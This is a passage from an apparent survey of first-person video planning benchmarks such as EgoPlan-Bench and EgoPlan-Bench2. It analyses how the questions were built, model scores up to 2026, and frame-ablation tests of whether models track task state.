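Paired tests show that viewpoint affects what a model can recognize, and that the effect depends on the question. The worn camera's disadvantage is what it leaves out of the frame, but the tests do not support the general claim that first-person video is harder. VideoLLaMA3 did better with first-person than third-person video on all four question types in Ego-in-Exo Perception, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with it on average in EgoExoMem.

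Poor recognition probably harms planning. In VPA, for example, Patel and colleagues' planner did better when it had a correct list of past steps.

However, a drop of 6.7 points in recognition could come with a larger drop in planning, a smaller one or none. Some recognition errors, such as naming the wrong hand, make no difference to the plan, while a single error about whether the tea bag is in the cup can ruin it. A model can also make up for missing evidence with general knowledge, as Qwen3.5-9B may have done in the *LADDER* robot tests, where it often named a valid next step without tracking the scene correctly. Conversely, a model may recognize everything in the kitchen and still put the steps in the wrong order.

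To measure how viewpoint affects planning, researchers would need to ask the same planning question about video from each camera. They could stop both recordings in an Ego-Exo4D pair at the same moment, state the goal and ask for the next step, once with each video and once with both. None of the paired benchmarks here does this. EgoExo-Next comes closest, with separate questions about the next moment in first-person and third-person video. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about ten points higher on the first-person questions, but the two sets come partly from different recordings, so the difference can't be attributed to the camera. Li and colleagues also ask what the scene will look like next, without stating the person's goal.

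## EgoPlan-Bench and EgoPlan-Bench2: choosing the next action from first-person video

EgoPlan-Bench tests planning, which the paired benchmarks leave out, but because it uses only first-person video, it can't show what changes with the viewpoint. Chen and colleagues released it in 2023. A year later Qiu and colleagues, including five of the same researchers, released EgoPlan-Bench2, which covers more kinds of activity and has stricter filters.

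Other benchmarks already used first-person video, but mostly for comprehension questions. EgoSchema (2023) has multiple-choice questions about three-minute clips from Ego4D, for example about what the camera wearer was mainly trying to do. The model gets the whole clip before answering, so it only has to interpret what has already happened. EgoTaskQA (2022) has questions about people's actions and how these change objects, and EgoPlan-Bench and EgoPlan-Bench2 both class it as a comprehension test.

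Qiu and colleagues put EgoThink (2023) in the same class, but it comes closer because, as Chen and colleagues note, it contains some planning questions. These are few and handwritten, and each comes with a single image. One image of the tea-maker's counter can show that the kettle has boiled, but not that a tea bag is already in the cup, below the rim. A later version, VidEgoThink, uses video, but Qiu and colleagues count only 9 scenes from 76 videos in its planning part.

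### From narrations to questions

Chen and colleagues started from the footage and narrations of EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D and turned them into questions in six steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites Ego4D's narrations as short phrases like "open yogurt", the form that EPIC-KITCHENS already uses.
2. GPT-4 reads the time-stamped phrases for a whole video and works out what the person was trying to do, at three levels of detail. "Make coffee with milk and toast with butter and jam" splits into making the coffee and making the toast, and the coffee splits again into brewing it and adding the milk. Asking for all the goals at once had worked less well on long videos.
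3. The program keeps goals at any level that took between 4 and 20 actions.
4. Each action under a goal becomes the right answer to one question, so a goal with seven actions produces seven questions.
5. The program picks three other actions at random from the same goal as distractors.
6. The video for each question runs from the start of the task to half a second before the action. Without that gap, a hand already touching a tap would reveal that the next action is to turn it.

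Ten annotators then checked the questions in pairs, each choosing an answer independently. If several actions served the goal and involved objects visible in the last frame, they were to pick the one that should come first. They could skip a question that was unclear or had more than one reasonable answer. A question stayed in only if both annotators' answers matched the recording.

This left 4,939 questions from 419 scenes, with about 3,300 different goals. The answers to 3,355 of the questions are public, and most published scores use this validation set. Chen and colleagues keep the other 1,584 answers private so developers can't train on them.

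Chen and colleagues' original scoring method computes how likely the model would be to write each of the four actions as its answer, and counts the most likely one as the model's choice. The model doesn't pick a letter, so the order of the options makes no difference. They also consider this closer to real use, since an assistant has to produce the action itself. However, a common phrase can be more likely than an unusual one for reasons unrelated to the video.

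### The meat and the yogurt

In one question, the camera wearer's goal is to mix meat with yogurt. The video shows them opening the yogurt, scooping some out and putting it on the meat. In the last frame, the yogurt is back on the counter, and the meat has white paste on it and needs stirring.

GPT-4V, OpenAI's version of GPT-4 that also accepts images, chose adding yogurt to the meat as the next action. To find out why, Chen and colleagues had it summarize the progress and describe the last frame before choosing. Its summary correctly included the wearer taking off the lid and measuring yogurt with a spoon, but left out that the yogurt had gone onto the meat. It also described the last frame as a hand holding a spoonful of yogurt.

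Adding yogurt to the meat would have been sensible if the wearer had really been holding a spoonful of it. GPT-4V's error seems to have been in tracking how far the wearer had got (the execution state) rather than in listing the steps. Such errors lead to wrong answers because the distractors can be real steps of the task that the wearer has already completed, as adding yogurt is here.

### Early scores and the errors behind them

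Chen and colleagues tested 28 models on the validation set, and most scored between 26% and 31%, just above chance. GPT-4V scored highest, at 37.98%, and the best open model, XComposer, scored 37.17%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the three kinds of error that Chen and colleagues describe still help show what the questions require.

First, models chose actions that were worded like the goal. The three best models did much better on questions where the wording of the right answer closely resembled that of the goal. This suggests that they relied partly on the text, even though all four options belonged to the same task.

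Models also missed things that had already happened, as with the yogurt. In another example, a model's answer was to pour olive oil on a salad that already had it. Accuracy generally fell as the number of past actions grew.

In the third kind of failure, a model doesn't apply everyday knowledge, for example by telling someone who is storing leftovers to put the container away before closing it. The evidence for this failure is weaker because it comes from individual examples, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the other two across the validation set.

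### Training on the same kind of question

Chen and colleagues also used their pipeline to make a training set, EgoPlan-IT, with 50,000 questions. They skipped the human checks to save effort. They took all the videos from EPIC-KITCHENS so that they could use the benchmark's Ego4D questions to test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar footage. They trained Video-LLaMA, an open model, on these questions, 50,000 examples of listing the actions in a video, and 164,000 general examples.

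| Model | EPIC-KITCHENS questions | Ego4D questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 38.40 | 36.90 | 37.98 |
| Video-LLaMA before training | 27.88 | 30.44 | 28.58 |
| Video-LLaMA after training | 54.65 | 44.42 | 51.83 |

The model gained 27 points on EPIC-KITCHENS and 14 on Ego4D, the new source, so roughly half of the improvement carried over. That is a substantial effect for half a day of training on eight graphics processors.

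Some of the gain may come from training on a task much like the test. During training, Chen and colleagues penalized the model whenever it rated a wrong action from the same goal as more likely than the right one, and the benchmark's scoring makes almost the same comparison. The model still reached 48.94% without this penalty, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

The model also received video that had been split into a separate clip for each of the last four actions, plus the current frame. An assistant in smart glasses would have to find where one action ends and the next begins, which already caused errors in VPA.

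A much larger experiment in *ACE-Brain-0.7* supports the idea that first-person training data matters. Its developers trained the same open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on a mixture of robot, simulation and first-person examples, and then again without the first-person ones. The model scored 72.7% on EgoPlan-Bench with the first-person examples and 58.7% without them. The second version had about a third fewer training examples, but the two versions scored within 1.6 points of each other on each of the five other benchmarks, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the gap. Familiarity with the format may explain some of it, since the first-person examples included many next-step questions with wrong options taken from the same task.

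### What EgoPlan-Bench2 changed

EgoPlan-Bench2 has 1,321 questions from 1,113 Ego4D videos. The questions cover 24 scenarios in four areas: daily life (439 questions), work (404), hobbies (295) and recreation (183). Some scenarios, like blacksmithing and laboratory work, require specialist knowledge. Most of the questions in the original EgoPlan-Bench come from EPIC-KITCHENS, but its instructions to annotators also mention laundry and tidying a room, so Qiu and colleagues exaggerated when they criticized it for covering only kitchens.

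The basic pipeline is the same, but the instructions for finding goals are tighter. GPT-4 had to ignore aimless activity, such as strolling or chatting, and leave out actions that did not serve the goal. It also grouped each goal's actions by meaning, so that the program could choose distractors that weren't rewordings of the right answer.

The larger changes address shortcuts that could let a model answer without planning. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 each question without any images and removed the questions it got right. To keep lucky guesses from counting, they repeated questions with the options in different positions.

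They also replaced the fixed half-second gap before the action. Ego4D gives each action a single time stamp rather than a start and an end, so both teams had to estimate when an action began. The formula divides the average time between narrations in a video by 4.9 and uses the result as the length of every action. With a narration every 4.5 seconds, which is about average for Ego4D, each action is assumed to last 0.9 seconds. An action that really takes three seconds could already be under way half a second before its estimated start. The wearer might also be looking elsewhere at that moment, or moving so fast that the frame is blurred.

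For EgoPlan-Bench2, the program instead takes five frames, a quarter of a second apart, from around the start of the action. InternVL-1.5, an open multimodal model, puts each frame through two checks, with GPT-4 judging its answers:

- InternVL-1.5 tries to name the next action from the frame alone. If it succeeds, the frame gives too much away and the program rejects it.
- It must also be able to find every object that the right answer mentions. If it can't, the program rejects the frame for showing too little.

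In the tea example, a frame that shows the kettle already tilting over the cup would fail the first check, and a frame where the wearer has glanced out of the window would fail the second. Human annotators then reviewed the remaining questions and kept those where the action they chose matched the one in the recording.

Early scores on EgoPlan-Bench2 were even lower than on EgoPlan-Bench. Most of the 21 models scored between 23% and 27%, and GPT-4V led with 32.63%. It scored higher on daily life (36.67%) than on work (27.72%), which would make sense if it had learned more about cooking and laundry than about metalworking.

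The results don't establish that video length has a general effect on performance, although Qiu and colleagues report a decline on longer videos. GPT-4V's score dropped slightly, from 33.62% on videos of up to 30 seconds to 31.54% on longer ones, but 14 of the 21 models scored higher on the longer videos, and nearly all the scores were close to chance.

Their study of GPT-4V's mistakes is more informative. They found five types: misreading the last frame, misunderstanding what had happened, confusing the order of events, missing events between the sampled frames, and reasoning poorly from a correct description. In one example, the wearer gets into a car and takes out the key. GPT-4V recognized the inside of the car when given only the last frame, but when given all the frames, its answer was that the wearer was still outside and should get in.

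In another example, the wearer has already switched on a machine, but GPT-4V gives pressing the switch as the next action. The model received eight frames from the video, and the wearer pressed the switch between the last two, so the model could not reliably infer the press from its input. Eight frames spread over a five-minute video are more than 40 seconds apart. Some of the low early scores therefore reflect how little of the video the models received.

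### How far a record of past actions helps

Qiu and colleagues then tried to improve GPT-4V's answers without training it. They gave it extra information about the past or the present and had it reason step by step. These tests used 869 questions, because the provider's content filter blocked some of the videos.

| Added to the question and frames | GPT-4V's score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.80 |
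| A general description of the video | 32.45 |
| GPT-4V's own list of past actions | 36.71 |
| Boxes drawn around key objects in the last frame | 37.63 |
| Its own list, the boxes and step-by-step reasoning | 42.81 |
| The same, taking the most common of five answers | 43.04 |
| The true list of past actions, from the narrations | 51.67 |

The best version of the method added about ten points. Descriptions of the video did not help, perhaps because they mention the setting but not which steps are complete. A short, ordered list of actions helped more, and the correct list alone scored almost nine points higher than the full method. Keeping track of progress was therefore a major weakness.

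However, a model might score even 51.67% with little planning. The distractors are other steps of the same task, so the wearer has often completed some of them already. A model that knew exactly which steps were done could rule those out and guess among the rest. Suppose that questions are spread evenly over the steps of a task and that no step repeats. The right answer is then equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth of the four options in the order the wearer did them. Ruling out the earlier ones leaves four, three, two or one, so guessing gives an average score of (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) / 4, or about 52%.

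This is only a rough guide, because steps like picking up a knife recur and the filters may have removed more questions from some parts of a task than others. But it suggests that GPT-4V, given a perfect record, did no better than someone who crosses out finished steps and guesses. Only a score well above 52% would suggest that a model also knows which remaining step comes next.

### Scores in 2026

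The leading models are now well past that point on EgoPlan-Bench. In November 2026, *ACE-Brain-0.7* reported 75.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 74.5% for the ACE-Brain-0.7 model and 70.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Progress on EgoPlan-Bench2 came later. In November 2025, the Xiaomi Embodied Intelligence Team's *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) reported 43.0% for its own model, whose training data included part of EgoPlan-IT, and almost the same for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By June 2026, a robotics model in *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) had reached 53.8%, about ten points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In September, *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) reported 69.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 62.1% for its own much smaller model.

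The table combines percentage scores from two comparisons, with GPT-4V's original results for reference. A dash means the comparison did not include the model.

| Model | EgoPlan-Bench, November 2026 | EgoPlan-Bench2, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 | 74.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1 | – |
| PhysBrain 1.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
| Embodied-R1.5 | 60.5 | 53.1 |
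| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 48.4 |
| MiMo-Embodied | 42.1 | 37.9 |
| GPT-4V (original papers) | 38.0 | 32.6 |

EgoPlan-Bench2 still seems harder than EgoPlan-Bench. Eight models, some not shown here, appear in both 2026 comparisons, and six of them scored lower on EgoPlan-Bench2.

Questions about the first step of a task provide the best evidence that current models do more than rule out completed steps. In 502 of the EgoPlan-Bench questions, the right answer is the first step, so there are no completed steps to rule out. GPT-6 Astra still got 69.9% of these right, compared with 76.9% of the others. It must be using the goal and the current view to work out where to begin, or picking up hints about what the wearer is about to do.

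The wording of the options may still help models a little. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% when the right answer was the longest of the four options and 73.3% when it was the shortest, and the other two leading models showed a similar gap. Longer answers may also be legitimately easier because they can name more specific objects.

Comparisons across years and papers need some caution because scoring methods differ. The original EgoPlan-Bench method compares the probability a model assigns to each answer, while the 2026 results use the option the model states. *ACE-Brain-0.7* used different programs to read the answers of open and closed models. *PhysBrain 1.5* ran closed models at their lowest reasoning setting, so GPT-6 Astra and the others might score higher with more reasoning.

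Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. *MiMo-Embodied* lists the open model InternVL3.5-8B at 42.9% on EgoPlan-Bench2, a figure its developers did not obtain with their own evaluation code. *Embodied-R1.5* puts the same model at 31.6%. The MiMo-Embodied model scores 43.0% in its own paper and 37.9% in *PhysBrain 1.5*. *Embodied-R1.5* attributes such differences to the improvised test scripts many teams use, and releases a shared set of tools to replace them. Until more teams use the same tools, a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence that one model is better.

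### What the filters remove

Both benchmarks favor moments when the wearer can see what they need. Qiu and colleagues justify this by saying that a model can't choose to pick up scissors that are not in view. This rule is fair for a multiple-choice test with one right answer, but a real assistant could suggest looking for the scissors in a drawer, just as it could send the tea-maker to the fridge.

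EgoPlan-Bench2 goes further by choosing the most suitable of several frames, whereas an assistant has to work with whatever the camera shows when the wearer asks for help, including a blur or a wall. The selection also depends on what InternVL-1.5 could recognize in 2024. If the model missed a small or half-hidden object, the program rejected the frame, so the benchmark probably has too few of the visually difficult moments that would distinguish today's models.

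The check for frames that give the answer away has the opposite problem, because a stronger model may notice a slight hand movement that InternVL-1.5 missed. Giving a model only the last frame can show how much it relies on such cues, and ACE-Brain-0.7's developers have done this for EgoPlan-Bench.

Filtering with GPT-4 may also have made GPT-4V look worse than it was. The two models are closely related, so they probably make similar guesses from the text. Qiu and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without images, which left questions that GPT-4V was more likely to guess wrong from the text.

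This filter would lower the scores of unrelated models less. GPT-4V's advantage over InternVL-2 may therefore be larger than the measured two points or so, and the rise from 32.6% to 69.3% may slightly overstate two years of progress. Qiu and colleagues did not report GPT-4V's score on the unfiltered questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### What counts as the right answer

Chen and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of human-level planning, but neither team reports how well people do. The annotators' results can't serve as a human baseline, because a question stayed in only if their answer matched the recording, so their score on the final set is 100% by design.

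A new group of people would probably do well, since two annotators independently reached each answer on EgoPlan-Bench. They would still get some questions wrong, since some will have been kept only because both annotators happened to make the same guess. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 75.9% and human performance is therefore unknown. The share of questions that the annotators rejected would at least show how often sensible people disagree with the recording, but Chen and colleagues don't report it.

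The right answer also depends on what one person did. In one mistake that Qiu and colleagues analyze, the goal is to prepare to eat, and the wearer has just put a mask into a bag. The options are to zip the bag, take out cutlery, raise the right sleeve, or pick up a pack of cutlery from the table. GPT-4V chose to pick up the pack, but this counts as wrong because the wearer zipped the bag first.

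GPT-4V did misread the video as showing the wearer reaching into the bag to get something. But picking up the cutlery is still a good way to prepare to eat, arguably better than closing a bag, so following that advice would not have disrupted the meal.

Such cases should be less common in EgoPlan-Bench, where annotators could skip questions with several reasonable answers. But when the order of two steps doesn't matter, as with adding salt and sugar, careful annotators will tend to skip the question. The remaining tasks then look more rigid than they are in real kitchens, and the benchmark can't test whether a model would accept a different but equally good order.

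The goals are another simplification. GPT-4 wrote them from a list of what the person had done, so they fit the recorded actions closely. Someone asking for help might state a vaguer goal or change their mind halfway through. The video also begins when the task begins, while smart glasses would have recorded what the wearer did beforehand.

### Why test one action at a time?

VPA tests plans of up to four steps, but Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for testing a single action instead. People adjust as they go, and a model that has to produce the whole sequence at once can't respond to what happens along the way. Errors also accumulate over a sequence, so it makes sense for models to master single actions first.

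To illustrate the second reason, suppose a model chose each step correctly 75.9% of the time and its errors were independent. It would get four steps in a row right only about a third of the time. Testing one step also reduces VPA's problem with order, because a model doesn't have to reproduce a long sequence of someone else's choices.

Picking the right next step from four options is weak evidence that a model can plan the rest of the task, so some later benchmarks require an entire plan in free-form text.

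The first reason is also only partly convincing. A model gets new video for each question, but that video always shows what the wearer did, not the result of the model's advice. If the wearer is making tea and the model's answer is to pour in the milk before the water, the next question still starts from a cup the wearer filled in the usual order.

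## Withholding or shuffling the video: what EgoPlan-Bench scores depend on

A model that answers an EgoPlan-Bench question correctly may have followed the whole task, relied on the last frame, or guessed from the wording of the options, and its score is the same in each case. To tell these apart, researchers keep the question, remove or rearrange the images, and measure how far the score falls.

Such tests began with simpler tasks. By 2018, researchers studying action recognition had found that one frame was often enough to identify the action, since a swimming pool in the picture already suggests "diving". Buch, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the "Video" in Video-Language Understanding*, applied the idea to questions about videos. They trained a small network to pick one frame from a shuffled sample and pass on only that frame, so the answer could not draw on order or motion.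 On NExT-QA, a question set designed to require an understanding of causes and timing, this method scored 49.2%, against 49.7% for a model that used the full video. On How2QA, another question set, it scored 65.1%, against 60.9% for the best video model.

*ACE-Brain-0.7* reports the most thorough tests of this kind on EgoPlan-Bench. Its developers were evaluating their own model, so their interpretation needs some checking, but the paper gives enough detail to do that.

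### Steps, state and what is possible now

The paper formalizes the distinction between the steps of a task and its execution state. The task structure, G, contains the steps, the rules about which must come before others, and a condition for when each step counts as complete. The execution state at time t, S_t, records the status of every step and the frames that establish that status.

Together, they determine the frontier, which is the set of steps that someone could take now:

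F_t = {k : step k is not done, and every step that must precede k is done}

When the kettle has boiled and the bag is in the cup, the frontier consists of pouring the water and fetching the milk. Taking the bag out is not on it, because the tea has not steeped. If a task has only one possible order, the frontier is the first step not yet done.

Choosing the next action requires both G and S_t. In EgoPlan-Bench, the wrong options are other actions under the same goal, and for the EPIC-KITCHENS questions, 99.5% of them are steps from the same recording. The model doesn't have to generate the steps because the question lists them. *ACE-Brain-0.7* therefore treats the structure as given and attributes wrong answers to misreading the state.

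A wrong answer will usually come from misreading the state, since leading models rarely seem to get the order of simple tasks wrong. But a model can still make an ordering mistake, because the options name some steps but not their order. It could correctly identify that the bag is in the cup and the water isn't, and still answer wrongly because it puts milk before water.

### Taking frames away

The developers ran their tests on two models. One was Qwen3.5-9B as released. The other was a copy trained on 3.7 million question-and-answer pairs about tasks, which they made from first-person videos, robot recordings and simulations. (The full ACE-Brain-0.7 model also learned to locate objects and estimate progress.) They changed the input in four ways:

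- No images, which leaves only the wording.
- The first frame only, which shows where the task began.
- The last frame only, which shows the present without the past.
- All the frames in random order.

They did the same with four other benchmarks. Cosmos-Reason1 has multiple-choice questions about physical tasks, RoboBench and *LADDER* test planning for robots, and RoboFAC is about robot failures. The table shows how many points each score changed, first for the trained copy and then for the original model. A dash means there was no such test.

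| Benchmark | No images | First frame only | Last frame only | Shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoPlan-Bench | −47.8 / −21.1 | −48.2 / −20.6 | −12.1 / −1.2 | −31.5 / −9.9 |
| Cosmos-Reason1 | −41.2 / −24.1 | – | – | – |
| RoboBench | −11.1 / −2.7 | −20.9 / −6.5 | −8.3 / −5.8 | −17.2 / −5.0 |
| *LADDER* | −17.5 / −14.2 | −9.9 / −14.2 | −1.6 / +2.4 | −1.8 / −3.8 |
| RoboFAC | −25.0 / −6.5 | −0.5 / +7.3 | −3.4 / +6.4 | −6.5 / −1.7 |

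Without images, both models drop almost to chance on EgoPlan-Bench, so they can infer little from the wording alone. The right answer is the longest option in 849 of 3,343 questions (25%), so always choosing the longest option would be no better than guessing.

The last frame matters far more than the rest of the video. The original model scores 48.8% with everything and 47.6% with the last frame alone, so it makes almost no use of the past. The trained copy does use the past, since it loses 12.1 points without it. But the images as a whole are worth 47.8 points to the trained copy, and the last frame alone recovers about three-quarters of that. (This is approximate, because the tests with altered frames leave out questions that have only one image.)

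A single frame can legitimately reveal a lot about the past through details such as an open packet or a wet chopping board. It can also show a hand moving toward the next object, and these tests don't distinguish between the two kinds of evidence.

Comparing scores on the Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS questions suggests that models gain little from frames that show the next action already starting. Such frames are more likely in Ego4D because its time stamps are less precise. If they helped much, models should do clearly better on the Ego4D questions. GPT-6 Astra scores only slightly higher on Ego4D (77.8%) than on EPIC-KITCHENS (75.2%), while ACE-Brain-0.7 (74.2% and 74.7%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (70.5% and 70.1%) score about the same on both. The two sets of questions could still differ in difficulty for other reasons.

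Shuffling the frames lowers the trained copy's score by 31.5 points, much more than removing the earlier frames does. Shuffling destroys the order of events, but it probably also hides which frame shows the present, so the model answers for some earlier moment. That would explain why the original model loses 9.9 points from shuffling even though it barely uses the past. The last-frame test is therefore the better measure of how much history matters.

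On *LADDER*, the trained copy loses only 1.6 points when given just the last frame. This may be because a block placed on a plate stays in view, whereas a tea bag disappears below the rim of a cup. RoboFAC depends even less on the sequence of events, as the first frame alone gives nearly as high a score as the whole recording.

The developers predicted that models could list steps without images but would need them to judge the state. The trained copy's results fit this prediction. Without images, it lost 1.5 points on listing steps in RoboBench and 3.5 in *LADDER*. On RoboBench, it also lost 13.0 points on naming the next step and 25.3 on judging whether a step was complete. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 73.7% on listing steps without images and 70.9% with them.

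### The same question at two moments

A model might do badly when images are removed partly because it has never seen inputs like that. The developers also ran a test with ordinary video. They took EgoPlan-Bench questions whose options include two consecutive steps and asked each question twice about the same recording, once with the video stopped one second before the first step and once with it stopped one second before the second.

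In the tea example, the question in both versions would be what to do next, and the options would include "put in the tea bag" and "pour in the water." The right answer is the bag at the earlier moment and the water at the later one. A model gets credit for the pair only if it answers both correctly, so a model that doesn't use the video always scores zero.

| Model | Correct on one question | Correct on the other | Correct on both |
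|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4% | 42.1% | 15.8% |
| After training on task questions | 68.4% | 71.1% | 54.4% |

If the original model's successes on the two questions were unrelated, it would get both right about 20% of the time. It does worse, which suggests that it tends to stick with one answer even when the kitchen changes. The trained copy gets both right 54.4% of the time, slightly more than the 49% its separate scores would predict. With only 114 pairs, the 54.4% has a margin of error of about nine points, but the improvement over the original model is much too large to be chance.

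Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, because the pairs come from EPIC-KITCHENS, which the developers also used for training. They removed evaluation material from the training data, but the model may still have been trained on similar footage. They report no paired results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

The pairs also don't show whether a model uses earlier footage, because the current view differs between the two moments and may be enough to answer the question. *TwinPast* (2026), a benchmark for models that process video as it arrives, pairs videos that have identical recent frames but different histories, so only the earlier footage can determine which answer is right. Random guessing gets both answers right in 17.8% of its pairs. A planning version could show two identical-looking cups of hot water, only one with a tea bag hidden below the rim.

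### Which wrong steps models choose

If models misread the state, their wrong answers should be close to the correct step. The developers checked this by locating each wrong answer in the recording. When ACE-Brain-0.7 was wrong, it chose one of the three steps after the correct one 43.4% of the time, 10.8 percentage points more than if it had picked randomly among the wrong options. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also chose these steps more often than chance, by 12.2 and 11.6 points.

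Qwen3.5-9B instead favored the three steps before the correct one, by 7.4 points. About half (50.8%) of its wrong answers matched the answer it gave when it saw only the first frame, compared with 28.0% for the trained copy and 25% expected by chance. In the tea example, the weaker model would choose putting the tea bag in again, while the stronger ones would choose taking it out before the water has gone in.

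A model that jumps ahead may have misread the current state, but it may also have the order of steps wrong or have chosen a good step that the wearer happened to do later. After boiling a kettle, someone could sensibly fetch the milk before pouring the water, but if the wearer poured the water first, fetching the milk counts as jumping ahead.

Like GPT-6 Astra, the other two leading models do worse on questions about the first step of a task than on the rest. ACE-Brain-0.7 scores 71.9% on first-step questions and 75.0% on the others, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 64.1% and 71.3%. First-step questions account for between a sixth and a fifth of each model's mistakes. This also casts doubt on the claim that models answer wrongly because they misread the state. If overlooking completed steps were the only difficulty, these questions should be easy, because no steps have been completed yet. A model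 could still wrongly assume that some step is finished, but at least some of these errors are probably about where to begin.

A test on RoboBench better isolates a model's ability to recognize the state of a task because it also supplies the order of the steps. The developers gave the models the complete plan for a robot's task as a numbered list and asked for the number of the next step. The trained copy got 51.8% of 674 questions right. Qwen3.5-9B got 18.4%, less than the 33.4% it would have scored by always giving the most common correct number. A model given the whole plan can still fail because it doesn't identify how far the robot has got.

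### Better plans, worse next steps

RoboBench also uses the same robot recordings for different types of questions. Models have to list all the steps of a task, name the next step, or judge whether a given step is complete. The table shows the scores, out of 100, reported in *ACE-Brain-0.7*.

| Model | Listing the steps | Next step | Is the step complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
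| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5 | 34.7 | 74.1 |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 | 67.7 | 52.1 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.9 | 22.3 | 63.9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads ACE-Brain-0.7 by 10.1 points on listing the steps but trails it by 13.1 on naming the next one. In the seven groups of tasks with enough questions to compare, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the best plans every time and ACE-Brain-0.7 was best at naming the next step in six, so the reversal isn't due to one unusual kind of task.

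The developers conclude that a model can know the structure of a task without knowing its state. That is plausible, but the reversal is weaker evidence for it than the tests with altered video. If ACE-Brain-0.7 were much better than Claude Opus 5.5 at reading the state, it should also be clearly better at judging whether a step is complete, but it leads by only 2.4 points there.

Training may explain part of the model's lead on next-step questions. The developers' training data included questions about a robot's next step with free-text answers, the same format as this part of the test. The model could have learned from them how annotators divide and describe a robot's actions. The developers also reworded the RoboBench questions and used another Qwen model to grade the answers on the first two tasks.

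Human scores raise another doubt about the next-step questions. Luo and colleagues found that people scored between 27.5 and 45.3 on the original version, depending on the type of task, and that several models did better. People are unlikely to be worse than those models at seeing what a robot should do next, so the scores probably depend heavily on whether an answer matches the step the annotator wrote down.

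### What, why and next in the same clips

If planning is a separate difficulty, models should do worse on planning questions than on comprehension questions about the same video. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *EgoIntent*. They cut 32 Ego4D videos into 3,014 steps of at most ten seconds and stopped each clip just before the result became visible. Models had to write what the person was trying to do, why the step mattered in the larger activity, and what would happen next. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human-written one.

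All 15 models scored lowest on what happens next. But so did people, as the results on a subset of 320 steps show.

| | What | Why | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 78.3 | 73.1 | 60.8 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo, the best model | 59.7 | 56.2 | 45.5 |
| Difference | 18.6 | 16.9 | 15.3 |

The best model is slightly closer to people on "next" than on "what" or "why", so the low scores on "next" don't show a particular weakness in looking ahead. The people judged that 32.8% of the clips had several reasonable continuations and that a further 29.1% didn't allow a reliable prediction. Models also don't get the person's goal, so the question is about anticipation more than planning.

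Pan and colleagues also altered the input for four models and found even less use of earlier frames than in the EgoPlan-Bench tests. Putting the frames in the right order improved the combined score for only one model, by 2.4 points. Three models did better with the last frame alone than with the full clip, by 2.7 to 7.4 points.

Adding 15 seconds of earlier video lowered all four models' scores, although one model's drop was within the margin of error. The models always received 16 frames, so more history meant fewer frames of the current step.

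### Do planning scores follow comprehension scores?

In *EgoTools*, a study of how models understand people using tools, Tian, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on EgoPlan-Bench and on EgoSchema and EgoThink, two first-person benchmarks that mainly test comprehension. The table lists percentage scores for the nine models with results on all three, leaving out the one the researchers trained themselves.

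| Model | EgoSchema | EgoThink | EgoPlan-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 70.3 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 69.6 | 61.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.0 | 61.0 | 42.3 |
| GLM4.1V-Thinking | 66.1 | 62.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 60.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 61.0 | 57.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 59.8 | 62.3 | 43.1 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 57.0 | 59.4 | 36.6 |
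| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 54.4 | 60.7 | 35.9 |

GLM4.1V-Thinking has the highest score on EgoThink and a good one on EgoSchema, but scores at chance on EgoPlan-Bench. Across the nine models, the correlation between EgoSchema and EgoPlan-Bench scores is only 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

The correlation rises to 0.65 without GLM4.1V-Thinking, whose near-chance score might reflect a problem with how it formats its answers. The low overall correlation is therefore weak evidence that planning and comprehension are separate. The models are also few and closely related. Among the models other than GLM4.1V-Thinking, the clearest sign of separation is that the two 4B versions of Qwen3-VL differ by almost ten points on EgoSchema but by only one on EgoPlan-Bench.

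A training experiment by Tian and colleagues gives somewhat better evidence. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about 185,000 examples from first-person videos of tool use. Its score rose by 10.9 points on their tool-use questions and by 3.0 on EgoThink, but fell by 1.4 on EgoSchema and by 7.1 on EgoPlan-Bench, even though the training included 5,000 questions about the next action. Better comprehension of first-person video therefore doesn't automatically improve planning scores, and neither does practice on next-action questions from a different source.

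The models tested in ACE-Brain-0.7 could do almost nothing on EgoPlan-Bench without images, so the benchmark does at least require the video. By contrast, on the tool-use questions, which have eight options, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 42.7% from the text alone and 51.7% with 64 frames, so most of its score came from the wording and general knowledge.

### How much of planning is state tracking?

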